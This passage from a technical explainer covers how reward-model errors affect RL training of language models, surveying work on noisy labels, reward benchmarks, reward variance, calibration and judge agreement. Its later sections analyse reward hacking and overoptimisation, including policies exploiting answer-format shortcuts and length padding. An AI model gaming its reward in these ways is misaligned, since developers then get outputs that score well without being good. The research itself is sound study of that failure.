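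Rad and colleagues' analysis leaves this effect out because it assumes updates too small to reach the clipping limits. That is reasonable when J is well above zero, but when J is zero, the reward provides no systematic signal to outweigh a small bias. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are, which it treats as different from learning from an informative reward.

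Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Both explanations could be true, since clipping could strengthen both recall of memorised answers and the habit of writing code. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without genuinely improving its capability.

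Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the result for wrong labels. They rechecked the supposedly wrong labels and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some labels gave the right answer in a different form. After they removed these, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong labels worked no better than rewarding any boxed answer. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than it did after training on clean data, compared with 5 points lower in the original study.

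The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. In both studies, the model trained on wrong labels did better than the untrained one when it had a single attempt at each problem. Zhu and Kang found that it did worse than the untrained model when given several attempts, which supports the view that it had learned no new mathematics. They also found that random labels reduced accuracy below the starting level. This doesn't contradict the coin-flip result, because their random labels were arbitrary numbers used as answer keys, so the reward still depended on what the policy wrote.

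Their evidence on real mistakes matters more for practice. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. In their mathematics experiments, even 10% wrong labels lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and they found no harmless level of noise.

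### Errors that are not random

If the answer key is wrong for a question, the error is systematic. Whenever the question comes up, the checker rejects every correct output and accepts every output that gives the key's wrong answer. J is below zero for that question, even if it is 0.9 over the whole dataset.

How much harm a wrong label does depends on the policy. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training reinforces a wrong label only if the policy can produce that answer. If no output matches the label, all the scores are zero and there is no update. A wrong label does more harm when it matches the policy's most common mistake. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were of this kind, and the policy's average reward was 149% higher on them than on correct labels.

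Correct labels on some questions can compensate for many wrong labels on others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and found that, in most settings, training with up to 30% wrong labels gave results close to training with clean ones. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, but its performance on graph problems had already suffered at 50%, as had Llama's performance. Because of these differences, an error rate that is acceptable in one project may not be acceptable in another.

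The same problem can arise among the outputs to a single prompt. J uses the average false-positive rate over all bad outputs, and Rad and colleagues assume that every bad output has the same chance of acceptance. The invented scorer in the table accepts 80% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, as in the earlier example, but all its false positives are one kind of bad output. The last two columns give each kind's share of outputs under the ideal policy for a stronger and a weaker KL penalty.

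| Kind of output | Share at the start | Chance of acceptance | Average advantage | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 80% | 0.70 | 78% | 15% |
| Bad, ordinary | 45% | 0% | −0.90 | 1% | 0% |
| Bad, always accepted | 5% | 100% | 1.11 | 21% | 85% |

J is still 0.7 at the start, and the average gap between good and bad outputs is still 1.41, but the bad outputs that always pass now have the largest advantage. With the stronger penalty, training helps, because most of the probability that the ordinary bad outputs lose goes to good ones. With the weaker penalty, the bad outputs that always pass take over. In both cases, the scorer stays the same, but as the policy produces fewer ordinary bad outputs, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100%. J falls to −0.14 with the stronger penalty and −0.20 with the weaker one.

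A positive J is therefore not enough when errors are systematic. The scorer also has to accept good outputs more often than it accepts any kind of bad output the policy can learn to produce. False negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives, because a policy whose correct answers are rejected in one format can switch to another. In experiments on arithmetic, Egashira and colleagues found that random errors and the rejection of correct answers in a common format mainly delayed learning, while systematic false positives could halt or reverse it, even when they were rare at the start.

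Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate J early, which takes little labelling. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the standard error of J for the scorer in the example is only about 0.05. But if the bad outputs that always pass made up 0.1% of what the policy writes, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them about 82% of the time. A training run the size of Rad and colleagues' generates about 164,000 outputs, so even if the share of these bad outputs stayed at 0.1%, the scorer would accept about 160 of them.

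## Why accuracy on a benchmark is not enough

Youden's index suits a scorer that only accepts or rejects. Most reward models return a graded score, and researchers mostly evaluate them by ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which the scorer gives the better output the higher score. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred output y⁺ and one or more worse outputs y₁⁻ to y_K⁻:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[r(x,y^+)>\max_{k}\,r(x,y_k^-)\Big]$$

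S is the set of examples, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Random guessing scores 50% when each example has one worse output and 25% when it has three. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them all into a tenth of their range leaves it unchanged.

### Current benchmarks

By 2025, the best reward models scored 95% or more on the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one good output out of four, on prompts that cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the model should score every right answer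 above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

RM-Bench, another common test, has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. As *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it, the wrong outputs contain a deliberate error and the outputs differ in polish, so a scorer does well only if it values substance over style. *Skill-RM* (2026) published these scores in June 2026:

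| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM judge, built on Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| Skill-RM judge, built on Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| INF-ORM, built on Llama-3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 |

A reward model with a good average score can still have a serious weakness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for each of RM-Bench's three difficulty levels. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on the easy level but 42.1% on the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. It therefore chose the wrong output more often than the right one on the hard level, as one would expect if polish raised an output's score. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork model with 84.1 overall scored 98.4 for staying on topic but 66.3 for following precise instructions.

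RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several outputs, but they predict its usefulness in training less reliably. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 outputs from the same language model, and the reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen outputs. When the team used 17 reward models in PPO, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy or had learned from different prompts, and some of the highest scorers hardly improved the policy at all. The original RewardBench may have predicted training results even less well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on it went with worse results after training.

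Choosing the best of 16 outputs depends only on how the scorer orders them. A policy gradient also uses the size of the gaps.

### Spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these gaps by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

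On the right, y and y′ are two outputs that the policy generates independently, so the variance is small when the scorer gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to generate. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without separating the outputs any better, so scorers should be put on the same scale before their variances are compared.

Suppose the policy writes four outputs with a probability of 25% each. The numbers below are invented.

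| Output | Real quality | Scorer 1 | Advantage | Scorer 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.015 | 1.0 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0 | −0.325 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.005 | 0.1 | −0.225 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.49 | −0.015 | 0.2 | −0.125 |

Scorer 1 orders all six pairs correctly, while scorer 2 gets only the three pairs that include A right and reverses the other three. Yet scorer 2's advantages are far larger. In the simplest model of training, where every output has its own parameter, average quality at first rises 25 times as fast with scorer 2 as with scorer 1.

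Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for real quality as well as the proxy reward. Low variance makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so the policy can't quickly move to a region where learning is faster. They also prove that, for any starting policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate scorer and much faster with one that misranks almost every pair. The second proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every output, which no language model has.

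GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reverses the result in the example. Scorer 1's advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and quality rises about 1.4 times as fast as with scorer 2. But the division also magnifies noise, so with GRPO the size of the spread matters only relative to the noise.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an algorithm without this division. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six reward models, with ArmoRM standing in for real quality. One of the six was ArmoRM itself with its scores pushed closer together, so that it ranked every pair perfectly but had the lowest variance. It raised real quality significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in real quality correlated with each property of the reward models as follows:

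| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only six reward models and the experimenters had built one of them to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. In the first passes, training on some reward models improved real quality more than training on ArmoRM directly, but with longer training that quality levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance also doesn't help if the reward model favours the wrong outputs. In a later test with four public reward models, training on the one with the largest variance raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest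 gain in quality.

Variance also depends on the policy. For example, if a scorer gives 1 to answers containing a worked proof and 0 to all others, a policy that writes proofs a third of the time gets a clear signal, but a policy that never writes them gets none. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with the same four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. A benchmark that gives every scorer a single rank can't show this. The dependence on the policy may also help explain why Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's origin mattered so much in PPO, although they didn't test that explanation.

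### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered example equally. Shang and colleagues instead classify scoring errors by their effect on the policy. Their theory is limited to a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy.

Suppose a policy can write one excellent output that scores 1, one mediocre output that scores 0.8, and 79 different bad outputs that each score −1. The scores come from the paper's simulations, and the probabilities are invented. In the table, an output's push is its probability times its advantage, which is how fast plain policy gradient raises its logit (the number the model converts into a probability). An output becomes more probable only if its push is above the average push over everything the policy writes.

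| Output | Probability | True score | Push | Score with an error | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | 0.284 | −1 | −0.004 |
| Each bad output | 1% | −1 | −0.004 | −1 | −0.0002 |
| **Average push** | | | **0.054** | | **−0.001** |

With the true scores, the excellent output has the largest advantage but loses probability, because the mediocre one is 20 times as common and receives nearly all of the upward update. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, there is little left to compare, and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent output is rare enough at the start.

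Scoring the mediocre output as −1 is an error that lowers ranking accuracy, because the scorer no longer ranks that output above the bad ones. But the error is beneficial, because the excellent output now gains probability from the first update. This is why an all-or-nothing reward can beat partial credit. Such an error may be unnecessary if the mediocre and excellent outputs have a lot in common, because raising the probability of one then also raises that of the other.

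The same numbers can illustrate the other kinds:

- **Benign errors.** The policy's average true score is −0.62. If the scorer gives one of the bad outputs −0.7 instead of −1, the score is still below average and the output still loses probability. An error on an output that the policy almost never writes is also benign, at least for a while.
- **Harmful errors.** If the scorer gives a bad output a higher score than the excellent one, training can lead to reward hacking. A smaller error can also do harm. Suppose the common output is really worth −1 and the scorer gives it 0.8. The policy then gets stuck on a bad output, even though the scorer still ranks the excellent one first.

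In the proof, an error on a rare output doesn't affect training if the output's probability is below a threshold, and this threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An error that is benign over 100 updates may therefore affect training over 10,000 updates.

Shang and colleagues turned this into a harm-aware accuracy, which forgives a wrong order if all the worse outputs score below the policy's average:

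$$\mathrm{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\big\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

Here V̄(x) is the average score of the policy's outputs for the prompt, so computing the measure requires sampling from the policy. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and checked which measure best predicted the gain in quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted this gain better than ordinary accuracy and led to a better choice of reward model. Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training prompts. Giving more weight to outputs the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

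The team again used ArmoRM as a proxy for real quality, but they got similar results with a different proxy and with a GPT model as the judge, so a flaw in ArmoRM seems unlikely to explain the weak correlations.

### Stability under rewording

A scorer should give similar scores to two outputs with the same meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by altering RewardBench in 28 ways that should preserve either the meaning or the ranking. Some changes imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases or a sentence translated into Spanish and back. Others are meant to confuse the scorer, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program.

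In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced a leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had come from recognising the box. A policy trained against such a model could raise its reward by boxing its answers without making them more accurate.

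All ten reward models lost accuracy, including the large ones and those that generate a written preference. Some fell below chance on the more adversarial changes. Among the seven models that output a number directly, the one most accurate on the original test lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Other changes kept the outputs in the same order but shifted their scores greatly. Ranking accuracy can't detect such shifts, but they can disturb training, because a policy's outputs to one prompt differ in wording as well as in quality.

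Wu and colleagues also trained a more stable reward model by penalising differences between the scores of an output y and its paraphrase ỹ:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where s is the human rating and α was 10. On the hard chat questions, the loss of accuracy under the changes shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. The model had seen only paraphrases in training, yet it also coped better with most other changes. This had a cost, as accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On safety questions, the more stable model was less accurate even after the changes, at 73.1% against 75.3%. When each model chose the best of 64 outputs, a language-model judge preferred the stable model's choices in up to 59% of cases. The team didn't test it in reinforcement learning.

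Testing whether rewording changes a reward model's ranking of two outputs requires no new labels. If the ranking changes, the model must be wrong on one of the versions, regardless of which output is better.

### Calibration

Some scorers return a probability that an output is correct. Such a scorer is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually check this on a fixed test set, but the policy's outputs change during training, so the scorer may not stay calibrated.

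Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration throughout a training run. They work at FuturixAI and tested its 27-billion-parameter model, which reads a solution and returns a probability for "correct" and "incorrect" without generating text. They compared these probabilities with the next-token probabilities of a standard judge that used the same base model and prompt. They adjusted both judges once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and then froze them. Each judge scored 25,600 solutions while Qwen3-1.7B trained on mathematics for 100 updates, and the researchers used an answer key to determine which solutions were right.

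Expected calibration error groups outputs with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps. It was 0.074 for FuturixAI's model and 0.141 for the standard judge. Neither judge became more generous than the truth as the policy changed. Accuracy on MATH-500 after training was as follows:

| Reward | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
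| Random | 72.8% |
| Standard judge | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The better-calibrated reward did as well as the answer key. But it beat the standard judge by only 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1), so halving the calibration error did not clearly improve the policy.

Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that neither judge could improve the policy much in the 57% of groups where all eight solutions were right or all eight were wrong. The better judge's advantage was confined to the mixed groups, and it was moderate even there. When only one of the eight solutions was right, it ranked that solution first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the standard judge. Another, simpler reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the calibration error of a judge that underestimates every solution in the group equally.

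Calibration on one set of problems did not carry over to harder ones. A separate experiment used 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed and gave partial credit for the steps before the first mistake. FuturixAI's model gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. Correct solutions earned 0.73 on average and incorrect ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. The policy trained with this reward reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, though the difference could be due to chance. All of these results come from one run per reward, in mathematics only, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy.

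The same paper compares FuturixAI's model with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. After both had received 100 labels for calibration, Skywork was more accurate on RM-Bench (95.1% against 89.1%) and RewardBench 2 (89.4% against 85.2%). But when the task was to judge whether a single answer written by a language model was correct, Skywork was right 66.8% of the time and FuturixAI's model 73.5%. Skywork was trained on preference comparisons, so tests made of comparisons suit it. Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't train a policy against Skywork, so we don't know which model would have been the better reward.

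### Agreement with stronger judges

Rubric-graded tasks usually have no answer key, so developers check a cheap judge by how often it agrees with an expensive one. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked whether this agreement predicts the result of training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical questions, and the largest also on financial and legal ones. Twelve judges supplied the rewards, though not every combination finished. The researchers measured agreement against three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which also graded the trained policies.

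These are some of the results on the hard medical questions. F1 combines precision (the share of the criteria the judge marks as met that the reference judges also mark as met) and recall (the share of the criteria the reference judges mark as met that the judge also marks as met).

| Judge used in training | Agreement (F1) | Score of the 8B policy | Score of the 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
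| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, did have the lowest agreement. It gave poor results, and the smallest policy collapsed when trained with it, its average answer shrinking from 808 tokens to about one. But agreement was a poor guide to which of the better judges would train the better policy. Grok 4.20 agreed less than GPT oss 20B and trained a better policy.

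The most worrying case is Qwen3 8B, which agreed with the reference judges as often as Gemma 4 26B did but left all three sizes of policy worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause, but their screening data contain a possible clue. Qwen3 8B returned no verdict on 8.2% of criteria, and the agreement figures exclude such criteria. Nearly all the other judges chosen for training always returned a verdict. It is unknown whether the missing verdicts contributed to the failure.

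Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B, mostly because the smaller models cost less per token. Averaged over the three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 1 point lower on a 100-point scale than those trained with the best judge in each setting. Picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy led to an average loss of 2.7 points, and the loss reached 6.2 points on the mixed medical questions.

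"Good enough" is a fair description of Gemma 4 26B in these experiments, but the team chose that description after seeing the results. The team didn't train a policy with a reference judge, so the price comparison doesn't rule out that an expensive judge would have done better. The runs also had no controlled repeats, which makes gaps of a point or two hard to interpret. In the financial and legal runs, answers grew to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end 35% to 96% of them were cut off.

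How much of the difference in policy scores agreement explains depends heavily on whether one judge, Qwen3 8B, is included. Without it, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the score differences associated with the choice of judge. Among runs of the largest policy with Qwen3 8B included, no measure of agreement accounted for more than about a tenth. Part of the problem may be that agreement treats every criterion equally, while the reward adds them up by weight and GRPO then compares the totals within a group.

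### Testing a scorer before training

A useful test would start from the training prompts and groups of outputs from the policy itself. Such a test can favor a different reward model than a test on other data. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained entirely on comparisons of the policy's outputs ranked 66% of pairs correctly on such outputs and 63% on outputs from other models. A reward model trained only on other models' outputs ranked 59% of pairs correctly on the policy's outputs and 76% on outputs from other models.

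People or a reference judge can then grade the same outputs. The developer should compare complete rewards within each group, count missing verdicts as errors, and check hard prompts separately, because a scorer may be overconfident on them. The developer should look most closely at mistakes that give a common kind of bad output an above-average score. It also helps to count the groups in which all the outputs are equally good, since training on those can't improve the policy much, whichever scorer is used.

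Paraphrasing some of the outputs gives a rough measure of noise. Suppose the scores within a typical group have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the scores for paraphrases of one output have a standard deviation of 0.05. Wording then accounts for about 6% of the variance within the group (0.05² divided by 0.20²). If the group's standard deviation were 0.06 instead, wording would account for about 69%.

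None of this is expensive compared with training. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading eight outputs for each of 100 prompts with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $107. Grading all 96,000 outputs of a full run would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma 4 26B, so a developer can afford to use Claude for the test and Gemma for training.

The test could still miss a failure like Qwen3 8B's, so a short trial run is worth the compute. The run won't settle small differences. After 50 updates, Agnihotri and Kapoor couldn't yet distinguish either judge from the answer key. But it can reveal that a policy is getting worse if an independent judge grades the outputs, which is necessary because the training reward may rise even as the policy gets worse.

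## What happens when a fixed scorer is optimised for long

A policy can get worse while its reward rises because training treats an overrated output exactly like a good one. We can write the score as quality plus error:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

The advantage splits in the same way. An output of average quality whose error is 0.3 above the group's average gets the same push as an output that really is 0.3 better. Training therefore raises the average error along with the average quality.

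The same thing happens if a developer samples many outputs and keeps those with the highest scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output that scores s, when quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar s)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

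Here q̄ and s̄ are the average quality and the average score. If the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error, an output that scores 2 points above average is typically 1.6 points better than average and 0.4 points overrated. This overrating is disappointing but not harmful, since a higher score still means a better output.

The harm starts when the error depends on something the policy can change. Suppose longer answers were nearly always better in a reward model's training data, so it learned that longer is better without limit. The rule works for the policy's early answers, but training makes the answers longer until they exceed the lengths in the data and the extra text is padding. A fixed scorer keeps rewarding the padding because it never learns from the new outputs. Gao and colleagues expect failures of this kind to explain most of the drops in quality they observed.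 These failures are examples of what economists call Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise, or that lower, the quality it stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average quality. The two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

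$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, moving from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the quality.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no plan with a higher proxy reward is worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Small differences in the rooms' value to the owner can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the last is worth 3, because that room is then worth more than the other two together.

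The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight possible policies. A language model can mix its outputs in any proportion, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose three outputs have qualities of 0, 0.4 and 1, and a scorer ranks them correctly, with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that writes the worst and the best output half the time each has an average quality of 0.5 and an average score of 0.5. Switching to a policy that always writes the middle output raises the score to 0.6 but lowers the quality to 0.4.

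Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. Over all policies that choose their outputs at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. With a single prompt, the second case requires the score to equal the quality apart from a shift and a change of scale, which no real scorer achieves. They conclude that learned reward functions are better seen as aids to training than as specifications to optimise.

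They also acknowledge that the definition is conservative, because it depends on whether a harmful move exists, not on whether training would lead to it. In an earlier study they cite, researchers built nine flawed proxies by hand, and optimising five of them led to reward hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with quality under some starting policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse than the starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition:

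$$J_q(\pi^{*}_{\text{proxy}})<J_q(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where J_q is average quality. On this definition, a policy whose quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.6 is not a case of reward hacking, although the developer has clearly trained it for too long. Overoptimisation covers that case too.

### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require fresh human labels throughout training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, defined true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

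They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n outputs and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no training of the policy. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

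The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement.

The first curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the height is α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, and by d = 10 the gain is back to zero. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so we can also calculate how many samples each point requires.

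| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples, n | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.60 |
| 3.16 | 10 | 60,000 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.50 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

The largest experiment used 60,000 samples, too few to show the fall with these illustrative coefficients. With a worse proxy, the fall would be visible within that many samples. If β doubles to 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5, which takes only about 1,400 samples to reach, and the gain there is 1.25.

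The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, where the gain is about 1.8. The formula doesn't hold for very small d, where its slope grows without bound.

The formulas fit the data but were not derived from a theory. But the team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

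Larger proxy reward models gave higher and later peaks, and so did more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in quality, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. With a KL penalty, the policy reached the same quality at each distance as it did without one, but stopped moving sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

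These experiments are also limited because they measure a proxy's errors only against the gold model, whereas human labels can themselves differ from what people want. Overoptimisation could therefore begin earlier in practice than the curves show.

### How much data a given amount of optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the qualities of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the outputs relevant. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the policy may use, the gain in quality is at most

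$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can't gain more than σ√(2K) under any scorer. And M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so the data can't reveal an output better than the best of those relevant to the prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that achieve a gain of this order.

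How far we can optimise therefore depends on how much data we have. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so a hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more nats. Quality improves even more slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter.

The reassessment explains the rise in the curves better than the fall. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each output at its expected quality given the data. Optimising such a proxy beyond the limit set by the data stops improving quality but never lowers it on average. The proof doesn't account for the confident errors a real reward model can make on outputs unlike any in its training data.

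In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model defined quality, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, log M for 99.0% and √M for 80.3%. That experiment hardly distinguishes √log M from log M, but √log M fitted significantly better with the larger proxies. The team selected or reweighted outputs that a fixed model had already written, without training a policy, and used no human preferences.

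### Low average error does not protect an optimised policy

Even a scorer with a very small average error may not avoid these problems, because the error is averaged over a particular set of outputs, and optimisation changes which outputs the policy writes.

Suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs have a quality of 0.8 and the scorer gives them exactly 0.8. The other 0.1% are worthless but score 1. The average error is 0.001, which looks excellent on any test. The formula for the ideal policy from the first section gives these results:

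| KL coefficient | Share of worthless outputs | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 5.2% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 95.7% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

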